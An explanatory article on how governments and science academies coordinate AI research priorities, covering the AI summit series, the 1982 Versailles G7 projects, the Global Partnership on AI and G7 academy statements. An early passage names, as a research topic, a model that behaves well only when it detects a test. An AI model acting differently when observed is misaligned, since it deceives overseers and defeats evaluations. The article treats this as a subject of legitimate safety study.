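# International coordination of AI research priorities through summits and scientific academies

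## What a research priority is, and how a summit might change one

International coordination of AI research priorities is the effort by governments and scientific bodies to agree on which questions about artificial intelligence most need study, and then to fund and carry out that research. Since 2023 its most visible setting has been the AI summit series, intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England, continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and will be held in Geneva in June 2027. The effort is older than the summits. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on a programme of shared research in 1982, and the science academies of those countries have written to their leaders about AI and related technology since 2018.

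A research priority is a question or field that a funder or research body chooses to support ahead of others. Setting one means giving a field money, staff or computing time that another field would otherwise have had, so a minister who only praises a field in a speech has not set a priority. Somebody usually loses out, which is one reason governments find it easier to agree that a subject is important than to agree on what to drop for it.

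Much of the discussion at the summits has concerned AI safety research, meaning research on how AI systems can cause harm and how to measure, prevent or limit it. A team might measure how much a chatbot helps a person who wants to make a pathogen, or look for signs that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Often the discussion narrows to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models change every few months, and a small number of companies build them. Researchers who want to study one therefore often need at least the owner's permission to probe it.

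### Who chooses the research

Companies, national funding agencies, universities and government institutes all decide what AI research gets done, with very unequal resources. TechSpot reported in June 2026 that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. Its 2025 spending was about eight times the US federal government's budget line for AI research, which the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House report to Congress, estimates at about $2.36 billion for fiscal year 2025.

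The comparison is rough. The OpenAI figures come from documents that the journalist Ed Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, described as audited and as verified by the Financial Times, so their origin is fairly solid. However, $10.59 billion of the company's research spending went to Microsoft, which supplies it with computing capacity, and a good part of the total probably paid for training commercial models. The federal figure leaves out AI work that agencies book under other headings, such as robotics or large computers. Even if the OpenAI figure were halved and the federal one doubled, the company's spending would still be twice the government's.

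Business pays for most research in other fields too. In 2024 it funded $592 billion of the $792 billion that the United States spent on research and development, in 2017 dollars, while the federal government funded $148 billion, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, a release from the federal statistics agency NCSES. AI is unusual in how much of what researchers study is held inside companies. Industry now produces more than 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and developers increasingly withhold their training code and the size of their datasets. Company executives divide staff and computing time between making models more capable, making them cheaper to run and making them safer. Foreign governments have no say in that division, and the company's own government can influence it only indirectly, by asking, regulating, or attaching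 conditions to what it buys.

A national funding agency works more publicly. The legislature approves its budget, the agency calls for proposals on a subject, scientists apply, and reviewers pick the winners. In the American figures for 2025, the largest sums belonged to the National Science Foundation ($549 million), the Department of War excluding its research agency DARPA ($430 million), the Department of Energy ($401 million), DARPA ($324 million) and the National Institutes of Health ($289 million). Military bodies held nearly a third of the total, and that portion is presumably the hardest to share with other countries.

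The National Science and Technology Council also lists what the agencies favour: basic AI methods, collaboration between people and AI, security and resilience, datasets and test environments, and standards and evaluation. It describes this work as research that "intentionally complements industry investments", so the agencies mean to pay for some of what companies leave undone. Several of these subjects would suit an international programme well. The stated purpose would not, since the same passage gives the aim as American "global dominance in AI". A sherpa who brings a proposal for shared research to Washington has to fit it into a budget whose authors wrote it for a race. (A sherpa is the official who negotiates a summit's agenda and texts on a leader's behalf before the leaders meet.)

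University researchers formally have the most freedom to choose what they study, but they need someone to pay for their students and computing. Stanford HAI counted 22,364 federal grants for AI between 2013 and 2024, with a median value of $304,000. A grant of that size supports a small team for a few years but is far less than the cost of training a frontier model. It is still enough to influence what academics study. When an agency calls for proposals on testing AI systems, researchers who had planned to work on something related will apply.

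Government institutes employ their own scientists and take instructions from a ministry. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American institute with the longest history in measurement, had $47 million for AI in 2025. Since 2023 several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and do or fund research on their risks. Government institutes are small, but they can probably respond to a summit faster than the other bodies described here, because a minister who has just endorsed a text can direct them without waiting for a call for proposals.

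### How an intergovernmental summit works

An intergovernmental summit is a meeting at which heads of government, or ministers in their place, deal with a subject in person. The host has a large early influence because it chooses the theme and draws up the guest list. When France took over the AI summit series, it renamed the meeting and widened the agenda to include innovation and economic opportunity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, describes these changes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute. Researchers who had expected the earlier emphasis on safety to continue had no way to insist on it.

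Switzerland began preparing for the 2027 summit by agreeing its plans with the previous host, India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). The ministry responsible for communications is leading the preparations, with the foreign ministry and others. The Council expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has ruled out any sponsor influence on the official agenda. That money pays for the conference, and a summit has no research fund of its own, so any research that follows must come out of somebody else's budget.

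In the months before a summit, the sherpas negotiate a declaration, a non-binding text that governments are asked to endorse. At the G7 it is called a communiqué. The host usually circulates a draft and the others propose changes. The sherpas put disputed phrases in square brackets until they find wording everyone can accept or delete the point, and leaders see the resulting text. Because any government can refuse to sign, general phrases are more likely to stay in the text than specific ones. Governments that favour other fields can still accept a sentence that only "recognises the importance" of one. Agreement can still fail at the last step. Sixty countries signed the Paris declaration in February 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

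Endorsing a summit declaration creates no legal duty. A treaty, by contrast, normally needs ratification at home and gives the other parties grounds for complaint if a state breaks it. A government that ignores a declaration risks some embarrassment, and perhaps questions at the next meeting, but only if somebody is keeping track. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) credits the series with real achievements, such as commitments from companies, but calls it an "improvised sequence" and urges governments to give it a more formal structure, including a settled approach to hosting, the secretariat and the agenda.

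Even if leaders endorse a sentence on the need for some line of research, it affects a university laboratory only if a ministry writes the subject into its budget, the legislature votes the money, an agency opens a call for proposals and scientists win grants. Each step can fail, and a head of government controls only the first. In the United States, even the president's budget is only a request to Congress, and a phrase in a summit declaration carries much less weight than that. For 2026 the White House requested $1,834 million on the budget line for AI, over $500 million less than the year before, though it put AI research across all agencies at $2.8 billion, presumably by counting work under other headings. It also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's computing and networking research from $1,962 million to $836 million. The National Science and Technology Council warns that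 final spending may differ from these requests.

Summits can also change research priorities more quickly. A minister can give an institute a new task, and governments can ask attending company executives for voluntary promises. Summits also indirectly influence researchers who see which subjects have official attention and guess where the next grants will be, though this effect is hard to measure.

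### What a national academy does

Governments rarely write research agendas without advice, and national academies are one of their older sources of it. A national academy is a self-governing body of elected scholars that advises its government. The Royal Society in London dates from 1660, and the US Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863. Existing members elect new ones for distinction in research, and ministers cannot dismiss them. This gives an academy some standing to offer unwelcome advice. But an academy may have few members who have built frontier models, because election favors researchers with long publication records and companies publish less than they used to.

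The advice usually takes one of three routes. In a commissioned study, a ministry or agency asks the academy a question and normally pays for the work. The academy appoints a committee, which gathers evidence, sends its draft to outside reviewers and publishes a report, often a year or more later. The process is slow, but an official is waiting for the report and may have a budget to act on it.

A joint statement is much shorter. Academies from several countries sign a few pages of recommendations, usually timed for a summit. The best-known group is Science 7, or S7, made up of the science academies of the G7 countries. Their statements carry the authority of many institutions, but no government has to reply to them. A statement published in the week of the summit reaches the sherpas after they have settled most of the summit's text.

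Academy members also serve on expert panels appointed by governments or the United Nations, where they generally speak for themselves rather than for their academy. Such a panel typically produces a scientific assessment, a report that summarises the evidence for governments without doing new research. An assessment can show where knowledge is thin, and a funder may act on that, but the panel has no money to fund the missing research. Some academies award their own fellowships and grants, but they can only try to persuade the bodies that control the large research budgets.

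### The four stages of coordination

The claim that a summit "agreed to cooperate on research" is vague because many steps separate a meeting from an experiment. We can test it by checking which of four stages have been reached: an agreed list of priorities, endorsement by governments, committed funding, and research done jointly or divided between countries.

Suppose countries A, B and C want to know how to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as repairing software or arranging a trip. Their scientists meet for two days and agree on a list of four priority questions, leaving out a dozen others that somebody in the room cared about. The first question on the list is whether an agent that behaves safely in a test also does so in ordinary use.

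At a summit some months later, the three leaders endorse a declaration that lists agent testing as a subject for joint work. This completes the second stage, although nobody has run a test yet.

Then A's funding agency opens a call worth $20 million over four years. B's ministry announces $15 million, but $12 million of it comes from a programme that B had announced the year before. C announces nothing. The headline figure is $35 million, of which $23 million is new. Counting the new money at this stage requires finding each budget decision and its date, because governments like to present old spending as the result of a new agreement.

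For the fourth stage, teams in A and B have to connect their work. They might run the same agents through the same tests and compare results. Or A might study agents that write code while B studies agents that handle payments, using a common method so that their findings can be combined. Dividing work this way differs from jointly funding something everybody uses, such as a shared set of tests. If A and B fund teams that never exchange anything, the countries have spent money on the same subject without coordinating. And if the best agents belong to a company in C that refuses access, both teams may end up studying weaker systems.

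The stages need not come in this order. Scientists in different countries often work together without a declaration, and leaders sometimes endorse a programme that is already under way. Joint research after a summit is therefore weak evidence that the summit caused it. Judging the summit's effect requires estimating what A and B would have funded anyway. It helps to know whether the call for proposals cites the declaration, whether the budget changed before or after the summit, and whether a similar country outside the agreement did much the same.

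### Dates of the AI summit series

Each host has picked its own name for the meeting. Swiss officials told ThePrint that they chose "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest inclusivity and neutrality. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists it as the fifth in the series. The United Arab Emirates is to host the next one in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

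| Host | Place | Date | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Bletchley Park | November 2023 | AI Safety Summit |
| South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| France, with India | Paris | February 2025 | AI Action Summit |
| India | New Delhi | February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit |
| Switzerland | Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit |

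## The Versailles summit of 1982 and the Global Partnership on AI

Before the Bletchley Park meeting, governments twice tried to use a summit to start joint research. The G7 leaders tried at Versailles in June 1982, for technology in general, and Canada and France tried in 2018, for AI alone. Each time, the sponsors at first proposed a more ambitious plan than their partners would accept.

### What Mitterrand proposed

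François Mitterrand, the French president and the summit's host, gave the other leaders a long paper, *Proposals for a Concerted Development of the World Economy* (G7 Information Centre, 1982). He argued that earlier industrial revolutions had begun with unemployment and protectionism, and that governments could shorten that phase this time by planning together. He wanted them to compare their research and development policies and to set targets for 1985 and 1990 as percentages of gross national product, though he gave no figures.

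He also listed fields for cooperation that needed heavy initial investment, including new energy sources, telecommunications, electronics, space, biotechnology, robotics and artificial intelligence. Each project could have a committee drawn from the participating countries' public agencies, and each country would pay a minimum contribution. This would have settled the first three of the four stages together, with a committee in place to organise the fourth. The same paper proposed a great encyclopedia of the world's cultures and a World Charter of Communication, which probably made it harder for the other leaders to take the rest seriously.

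The leaders accepted very little of what Mitterrand proposed. In their communiqué (Reagan Library, 1982), they noted that they had considered his report and agreed to set up a working group on technology and employment. The group was to consult international bodies, especially the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, and report by the end of the year. The communiqué set no spending target or minimum contribution.

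### The working group

The Working Group on Technology, Growth and Employment consisted of officials from the seven governments and the European Commission. It first met on 20 August 1982 and finished on 26 January 1983, according to a written answer to Parliament by Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, in Hansard (1983). France expected the other countries to send senior people, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Versailles Economic Summit* (2013), an archive entry for a British government minute. The United States sent George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser. The leaders' personal representatives, now called sherpas, oversaw the whole exercise, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1983). Scientific advice therefore reached the leaders through advisers whom governments already employed, and the national academies were not represented.

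The group decided by consensus, so any delegation could block a proposal, and Britain used this position well. An archive entry in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Working Group on Technology, Growth and Employment* (2013) summarises a minute that Robin Nicholson, Thatcher's chief scientific adviser, sent with the draft report. According to the summary, Britain had achieved its objectives, and Mitterrand's "ridiculous and harmful proposals" were not in the text. The entry does not list these proposals, but spending targets and compulsory contributions are the most likely candidates. Thatcher was less satisfied than Nicholson, and another of the Foundation's entries records her feeling that "we are once again losing out to the French".

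The group's report, in a White House file at the Reagan Library, sets out four criteria for choosing projects. A project had to:

- benefit from international cooperation and involve several of the countries;
- fall within the public sector or the clear responsibility of governments;
- promise a potentially major step forward if it succeeded;
- be of possible interest to developing countries.

The second criterion narrowed Mitterrand's list the most. The officials believed that companies should develop technology close to the market, and that governments should pay for basic research and long-term, high-risk work. Companies were already building factory robots, so the robotics project focused on machines for places too difficult or dangerous for people. Today the same criterion would exclude most research on frontier AI, because companies do it.

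The report proposed 18 projects, each led by one or two countries. The library's copy is missing some pages, but that copy and an American progress memo of October 1983 together identify 17 of the projects.

| Lead | Projects |
|---|---|
| United States | Remote sensing from space; high-energy physics; solar system exploration |
| United States and European Community | Controlled thermonuclear fusion |
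| France and United States | Fast breeder reactors |
| United Kingdom and United States | Advanced materials and standards |
| United Kingdom | Public acceptance of new technologies |
| France and United Kingdom | Food technology; biotechnology |
| France and Japan | Advanced robotics |
| France and Italy | Impact of new technologies on mature industries |
| France and European Community | Biological sciences |
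| France | Housing and urban planning for developing countries |
| Japan | Photosynthesis |
| Canada | Aquaculture |
| Lead not recorded in this copy | Photovoltaic solar energy; high-speed ground transport |

None of the 17 is about artificial intelligence as such. Robotics is the closest.

This is a rather weak list of priorities. The officials admitted that finding projects everyone agreed on would have taken much longer than they had, and that the choice "does not reflect the priorities of all delegations". Each government seems to have put in the subjects it cared about and let the others do the same. The United States, for example, led on particle physics and planetary exploration, where it already had large programmes. Consensus usually produces lists like this when, as here, nobody has to give anything up to add an item. The later AI summits had the same difficulty.

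### From endorsement to meetings

The leaders endorsed the projects at Williamsburg, Virginia, in May 1983 and again in London in June 1984, when they welcomed progress in "the eighteen areas of cooperation" (G7 Information Centre, 1984). In London they also gave the group the more specific task of identifying research on the causes, effects and control of pollution "where existing knowledge is inadequate". Thatcher confirmed that Nicholson, who by then chaired the group, delivered that report by the end of December 1984 (Hansard, 1985). Six months is quick for commissioned scientific advice.

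A government could endorse all 18 projects without taking part in every one. By October 1983, according to the memo in the Reagan Library file, the United States led or co-led six and had agreed to join six more. It stayed out of the remaining six, including biotechnology and food technology.

The memo also describes what had happened in the five months since Williamsburg, which was mostly meetings. The fusion group concluded that existing arrangements for cooperation worked and should continue. The physicists agreed that they needed much more research before they could define the next accelerator. American officials knew of no action on biological sciences. In photosynthesis, a committee running an existing exchange between Japan and the United States agreed to let the other summit countries attend its meetings. These steps were sensible, but few of them changed what anyone was studying.

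Britain did commit money to the project on public acceptance of new technologies. It called a meeting in June 1983 to discuss several proposed studies, then decided to pay for them itself and began placing contracts. According to the memo, this left only a minimal role for the United States and the other members. The project therefore reached the third stage but largely missed the fourth, because Britain alone was paying for research on a subject that seven countries had agreed was important.

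No common fund appears in the surviving text of the report, and several project descriptions suggest that none was planned. Work on food was to proceed "largely through existing mechanisms", and the photosynthesis project would use the existing framework for cooperation. The officials' main argument for working together was that budgets were tight and sharing long-term research would save money by avoiding duplication. This argument has some merit, but a finance ministry that accepts it will expect to spend less, and Mitterrand had wanted governments to spend more.

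### The robotics programme

The International Advanced Robotics Programme (IARP) came out of the project led by France and Japan. TIRAMISU, a European landmine-clearance project, traces the programme to Versailles and describes its aim as developing robots to spare people from work in harsh or dangerous conditions, which is very close to the working group's 1983 wording. The leaders did not themselves create the programme in June 1982, since their communiqué does not mention robots. The officials added robotics that winter, and by the following October they had held several meetings on the project's scope.

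The programme was still running in 2007. The United States planned to host the 26th meeting of its coordinating forum in San Diego that October, according to a US National Science Foundation award summary reproduced by Grantome. The programme had 16 members by then. The members listed by TIRAMISU include China and Russia, so it had grown well beyond the G7 to include countries that the original members regarded as rivals. The latest activity with a firm date is a January 2015 workshop in Lisbon on robots for dealing with disasters, explosives and other hazards. A Belgian military academy, a Portuguese research institute and the Portuguese navy's research centre organised it, according to an announcement by ICARUS, a European project on search-and-rescue robots.

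The members mostly held discussions together. At the forum, each country's delegates summarised their national research. The one-day workshop in 2007 dealt with shared control, in which a person and a machine jointly steer a robot. The award summary names no joint experiment. It predicts that the results will "influence research agendas across the globe", but applicants make such claims to win grants. The American money it describes paid for occasional meetings and workshops, while each country funded the research its own delegates reported on.

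Such exchanges can still be useful. A Japanese engineer who hears that a French laboratory has failed with one design may try another, and nobody would record that as coordination. But more than 30 years of activity is good evidence only that the meetings were cheap and people liked going to them. It is weak evidence that any funding agency spent more on robots for dangerous work than it would have otherwise.

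### Why the materials project did better

The Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards (VAMAS) went furthest towards the fourth stage. Britain and the United States led it. By 1986 it had grown to $2 million a year and started work in 11 areas, according to *Versailles materials project moves toward independence*, an article in the Materials Research Society's magazine.

Its basic method was the round-robin test, in which several laboratories measure the same material by the same procedure and compare results. If the results differ, the laboratories work out whether the procedure is too vague or somebody is carrying it out badly. At least four laboratories in each country, including those of 10 or 12 American companies, planned to take part in the tests of how ceramics and metals wear. France offered to make the costly ceramic samples for everyone free of charge. Another group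 set out to acquire three tons of two plastics, prepare five blends and circulate them for testing.

This was joint research in the strict sense, because a single laboratory cannot find out whether its measurements agree with everyone else's. There is also some evidence that the summit caused it. Bruce Steiner, an American member of the steering committee, said that there had been no international cooperation on such data and tests before, and that specialists had not realised how much they needed it. He had an interest in the project's success, so his account should be discounted somewhat, but it is still much stronger evidence than any available for fusion or space, where the partners were working together before Mitterrand spoke.

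Materials measurement suited cooperation unusually well. Companies compete over materials, but they all gain from an agreed way of measuring them, and sharing testing methods reveals few secrets. The cost was small enough for government measurement laboratories to cover much of it through their ordinary work. For the same reasons, testing methods might be a reasonable starting point for AI research that rivals could share.

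VAMAS also continued after the leaders' involvement ended. They were due to give up responsibility for all 18 projects at their 1986 summit in Japan. In January of that year, the United States and France signed a memorandum that would make VAMAS an independent body once the other partners had signed. The new status was also meant to help the European members secure funding. According to NIST's *Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards*, the American measurement institute and its British counterpart still alternate as chair and secretariat every three years. The steering committee held its 50th meeting in England in September 2025. In *50th VAMAS Steering Committee Meeting*, Nishijima (西島, 2026) describes VAMAS as the only Versailles project still running. If that is right, the robotics programme ended sometime after the Lisbon workshop.

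Versailles as a whole completed the first two stages within a year, though the list set few real priorities. National budgets funded each project separately. One of the 18 projects clearly produced lasting joint research, and it was among the cheaper ones.

### From an international panel to a partnership

The second attempt also began in the G7. According to Global Affairs Canada (2018), the group's innovation ministers agreed in March 2018 to hold a conference on AI in Canada that autumn with governments, academics and companies, and Canada was to set up a temporary working group to prepare it. That June, Canada and France jointly called for an international study group on AI. At the conference, held in Montreal in December, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced a mandate for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence.

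The model for the Global Partnership on AI was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists assess the published evidence and governments approve the summary line by line. This gives ministers a shared account of the facts to argue from. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, had made the comparison himself.

The United States stayed out at first because officials in the first Trump administration feared that the panel would encourage heavy regulation and repeat work already under way at the OECD, which adopted principles on AI in May 2019. By the G7 summit at Biarritz that August, the sponsors had renamed their proposal the Global Partnership on AI. The United States joined in May 2020, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, presented membership as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI. The Partnership started work in June 2020.

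The purpose changed along with the name: the new body was to help countries put agreed principles into practice through applied projects, and regular assessment of the science was largely dropped from the plan. The International AI Safety Report and a United Nations scientific panel later took up that task.

### How the Partnership worked

The founding members were the European Union and 14 countries: the G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. New members had to accept the OECD's principles. Membership had reached 29 by the end of 2022, but China never joined.

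In the Global Partnership on AI, ministers met once a year as a council, which set the general direction and admitted new members. Below it, a steering committee included government representatives and people from universities, companies, trade unions and civil society. The OECD provided the secretariat. Four expert groups did most of the substantive work, covering responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Governments nominated many of the experts, who served without pay alongside their ordinary jobs.

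Two centres of expertise supported the working groups. The Montreal centre, funded by Canada and Quebec, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. The Paris centre, at the French computing institute Inria, supported the other two. The centres supplied staff, managed projects and hired outside researchers when the volunteers lacked time. Japan opened a third centre in Tokyo in 2024.

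Projects at the Global Partnership on AI generally started with its expert groups, which proposed work for the coming year. The steering committee assembled the proposals into a plan, and ministers could direct it towards subjects they cared about. This protected the experts from having to write whatever a ministry wanted, but a finished report might reach a ministry where nobody had asked for it or set aside money to act on it. Under the Versailles programme, by contrast, a government led each project, and the American projects went to bodies such as NASA and the Department of Energy, which had their own staff and money.

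The Global Partnership on AI mainly produced reports, guidance and small pilot studies. One group of experts wrote recommendations to governments on using AI against climate change, published in time for the UN climate conference in November 2021. The Alan Turing Institute in London led partner organisations in several regions in a study of data justice, meaning who gains and who loses when organisations collect data about people.

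For researchers, the most interesting project concerned the systems that choose what people see on social media. Members of the responsible AI group proposed a way to find out whether these systems push users towards extremist material. A platform would show comparable groups of users different versions of its recommendations and let outside researchers see how the groups' behaviour diverged. The design is sound, and companies routinely run such comparisons for their own purposes. But the Partnership had no power to make platforms take part, and the method is of limited use without their data.

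### Why it seemed weak

Critics complained that the Partnership overlapped with the OECD, which had its own network of AI experts and had opened an online policy observatory a few months before the launch. Officials from the same ministries sometimes had to follow both. Others objected that a body without China could not be the global point of reference that Canada and France had first described, and that few poorer countries belonged at the start. Defenders could answer that the members shared enough values to reach agreement, which was part of the reason the United States had joined.

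The Partnership's funding was a more basic weakness. Canada, Quebec and France paid to run the centres, but members did not have to contribute to a common research fund or support the projects on the yearly plan. The Partnership could pay for a report or a pilot, but not for several years of salaries and computing time for a university group.

The Partnership's weakness became clear in 2023, when governments wanted advice about ChatGPT and the models behind it. The G7 asked the Partnership for help with its discussions of generative AI, but Britain called a new summit on frontier AI, and the governments that attended backed a new scientific report. The Partnership might have seemed the obvious place for both, since it was in its third year and had working groups, a secretariat and almost all the right Western members. Perhaps it would have moved too slowly, or Britain wanted something of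 its own. China's absence from the Partnership also mattered, because Britain had decided to invite China to the summit.

The Partnership completed the first of the four stages every year, but only in the sense that experts agreed on a list of projects. Ministers endorsed the general direction, usually without committing their own research agencies to it. The money kept the organisation running and paid for modest studies. Experts from many countries wrote reports together, which is a limited form of joint research, but no group of members divided a field among themselves or funded a shared programme of experiments.

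In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the members agreed to merge the Partnership with the OECD's work on AI. The combined body kept the Partnership's name and had 44 members, because every OECD country now belonged to it. The merger removed most of the duplication that American officials had objected to five years earlier. National agencies remained responsible for research funding.

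## Statements by the G7 science academies, 2018 to 2026

While Canada and France were planning their partnership, the science academies of the G7 countries were advising the same governments on AI through joint statements, a much cheaper method. Four of the statements the academies have issued as the S7 since 2018 deal with AI or closely related technology. The G7 leaders also publish their own texts, so anyone can check how much of the advice appears in them.

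### How the academies write a statement

The academy of the country hosting the G7 summit leads work on the statements. In 2019 the French Académie des sciences proposed three subjects, one of them AI, and hosted the other academies in Paris in March, according to *G7 statements 2019* (2019) by Leopoldina, Germany's national academy. The academies usually spend some months drafting. Leopoldina (2025) describes the subjects as linked to the summit's agenda, so the host government's plans influence the advice before drafting begins.

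Expert groups from the academies prepare the texts, and each academy then reviews and approves them, according to the Royal Society of Canada's *G7 science academies present joint statements* (2026). This review probably removes anything one academy strongly dislikes. An academy can apparently stay out of a statement without blocking it. The Royal Society's *G7 science academies release 2025 statements on advancing science for society* (2025) records that the Society signed two statements that year, on technology and on climate and health, while the other academies also issued one on migration.

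The academies give the finished statements to the host government, and the sherpas pass them to the other leaders. Canada received the 2025 statements on 8 May (Royal Society of Canada, 2025), 38 days before the summit. The gap was about two months in 2024 and more than three in 2019, but only about three weeks in 2018 and four in 2026. The sherpas are normally well into their negotiations by then, so an academy that wants a particular sentence in the communiqué would do better to talk to its own government earlier.

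The American National Academies' *Joint Science Academies Statements on Global Issues* describes the statements as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Those on AI rarely specify a sum of money, a deadline or an agency that should act.

### The four statements on AI

The G7 science academies' *Realizing Our Digital Future* (2018) covers digital technology in general, including AI. Nearly all of its six principles concern regulation, access or training. The academies wanted democratic oversight of internet providers and social media companies, action against monopolies, protection of personal data, and retraining for workers who lose their jobs. They also asked for reliable open data, which would help researchers, but proposed no research programme.

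In 2018, the G7 science academies also wanted developers to make machine learning systems that non-specialists could interpret. Developers generally could not meet this demand, because the behaviour of deep learning systems is hard to explain even for the people who build them. *Artificial intelligence and society* (2019) treated the same problem as a subject for research. The academies asked for work on explainable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can understand and challenge, and wanted developers to be open about how much performance they give up for explainability. They also recommended research on AI's effects on jobs, studies that combine computer science with fields such as economics and ethics, and staff exchanges between public research and companies.

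In 2019 the academies gave regulatory advice on private data, the monitoring of systems that keep learning after release, and international limits on autonomous weapons. The 2019 research agenda was on the whole better than the 2018 one, but it still gave a funding agency little help in choosing between, say, a study of job losses and one on explaining medical diagnoses, because the academies did not rank them.

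AI returned in April 2024 in the G7 science academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024), which the British Academy, Britain's academy for the humanities and social sciences, also signed. Most of its 12 points concern regulation. The academies recommended:

- legally enforced standards for AI-generated content;
- new copyright rules;
- democratic oversight of decisions to release powerful models openly;
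- testing and monitoring, ideally by independent bodies.

The research advice is shorter. The academies wanted governments to widen access to high-performance computing and set up intergovernmental research hubs. They also favoured work on AI methods that use less energy, independent long-term research by public institutions, staff exchanges with companies, and collaboration across disciplines. The hubs are the most concrete proposal for joint research in any of these statements, because a hub could take a programme straight to the fourth stage. The academies did not say who would pay for the hubs, where they would be or what they would study.

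In their 2024 statement, the academies wrote that as AI systems become more capable and harder to control, developers will need to give "formal safety guarantees" before deployment. A formal guarantee is normally a mathematical proof that a system will stay within stated limits. Nobody could provide one for a large language model in 2024, so the academies were presenting the solution to an open research problem as a condition for release. They did not advise governments to fund that research first, though they might reasonably have done so.

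The 2025 statement, *Advanced Technologies and Data Security*, draws on the International AI Safety Report, published that January. Leopoldina's president, Bettina Rockenbach, said that she and the partner academies had discussed how to manage and regulate AI applications and handle data responsibly. Mark Walport, the Royal Society's foreign secretary, called research fundamental both to developing useful applications and to "understanding and managing potential risks", and wanted the G7 to support international collaboration.

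### What the leaders took up

The G7 leaders met in Puglia, Italy, in June 2024 and in Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025. The table compares the 2024 research recommendations, and Walport's 2025 account of what research and the G7 should do, with what the leaders agreed.

| Recommendation on research | Year | Puglia, June 2024 | Kananaskis, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental research hubs | 2024 | No. The leaders welcomed a hub for AI in developing countries | No. They planned a network for AI in government |
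| Wider access to high-performance computing | 2024 | Partly, for partner countries | Partly, for small businesses |
| AI methods that use less energy | 2024 | Not in the section on AI | Yes, with a joint work plan |
| Independent long-term public research | 2024 | Only general support for frontier science | Only a general mention of AI research |
| Exchanges of staff between public research and companies | 2024 | Partly, as mobility between countries | Largely, to help businesses use AI |
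| Work across disciplines | 2024 | No | Not among the main commitments |
| Research to understand and manage risks | 2025 | Before the statement | Not among the main commitments |
| International collaboration | 2025 | Before the statement | Yes, but mainly on using AI |

The "hub" in the G7 communiqué from Puglia is the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which Italy was setting up with the UN Development Programme to build partnerships and support local AI industries. The academies had wanted places where governments would do research together, so the word's appearance in the communiqué is not evidence that the G7 adopted their proposal.

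The G7 leaders at Puglia came closer to the academies on other subjects. They promised an action plan on AI at work, wanted more countries to endorse declarations on military AI, and agreed to deepen coordination between their AI institutes. But they often chose weaker measures. The academies had asked for legally enforced standards for AI-generated content, for example, while the leaders planned a brand to identify companies that voluntarily reported on their compliance with a code of conduct.

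At Kananaskis the main subject was getting businesses and public offices to use AI. None of the four commitments in the leaders' statement (G7, 2025) concerns research on AI's risks. The leaders did set one shared research priority as part of their economic agenda, planning studies and workshops with the OECD on how small companies adopt AI.

CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity* (2025) describes several other plans, including a G7 AI Network to share tools for government and a joint work plan on AI and energy. By December, the G7 digital ministers (2025) reported that they had held joint workshops on these tools and were compiling a catalogue of shareable software. A G7 promise can therefore lead to joint work within six months when ministries want the result for themselves.

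The energy plan, which came a year after the academies raised the subject, is the best match in the table. But by mid-2025 governments had many other reasons to worry about the electricity that data centres use. Most of the matches have other plausible explanations like this. The Puglia leaders' promise to coordinate AI institutes more likely came from the Seoul summit, held the month before, which they wrote that they would build on. According to *Italy's G7 2024 Presidency, AI Safety and the Debate on Its Future* (Davies, 2024), Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, had also invited the Pope to the session on AI and expected him to contribute to an ethical framework.

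The G7 leaders can also influence the academies. The academies' 2024 statement begins with the Hiroshima Process, the guiding principles and code of conduct for advanced AI that the leaders had issued in October 2023. The academies were partly responding to the leaders, who then referred to the process again at their 2024 summit in Puglia. Anyone comparing only the two 2024 texts might mistake that reference for a sign of the academies' influence.

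Distinctive proposals are a better test of the academies' influence than broad subjects, because the leaders would be less likely to think of them independently. The research hubs were fairly distinctive, and the leaders did not adopt them. The leaders did more on energy use and staff exchanges, but many other people were recommending those too. The comparison gives little reason to believe that the academies changed what the G7 chose to research.

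### The study of 11 years of statements

The only systematic study of this question reached a more favourable conclusion. The InterAcademy Partnership, an umbrella body for 150 academies, paid Ben Bleasdale of CultureBase Consulting to compare academy statements with the leaders' texts. The InterAcademy Partnership's *A comparative analysis of themes across S- and G-Statements* (2024) covers 46 academy documents and 76 documents by G7 and G20 leaders from 2013 to 2023. (The G20 is a larger group that includes China, India and Brazil.)

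Bleasdale read each document and recorded whether it gave major, minor or no attention to each of 42 themes, such as oceans, ageing or AI. He then looked at whether the academies or the leaders raised a theme first. Sometimes the academies led, as they seem to have done on neglected tropical diseases. They wrote about these diseases in 2015, and the leaders gave them major attention that year and the next. The academies also featured neuroscience in 2016 and 2017, but the leaders mentioned it only in passing.

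The G7 leaders mentioned AI before the academies did, and Bleasdale suggests that the academies may have been responding to political demand. This finding deserves some weight because it is awkward for the organisation that paid for the study. It also makes it hard to credit the academies with putting AI on the agenda, though they could still have influenced what governments did about it.

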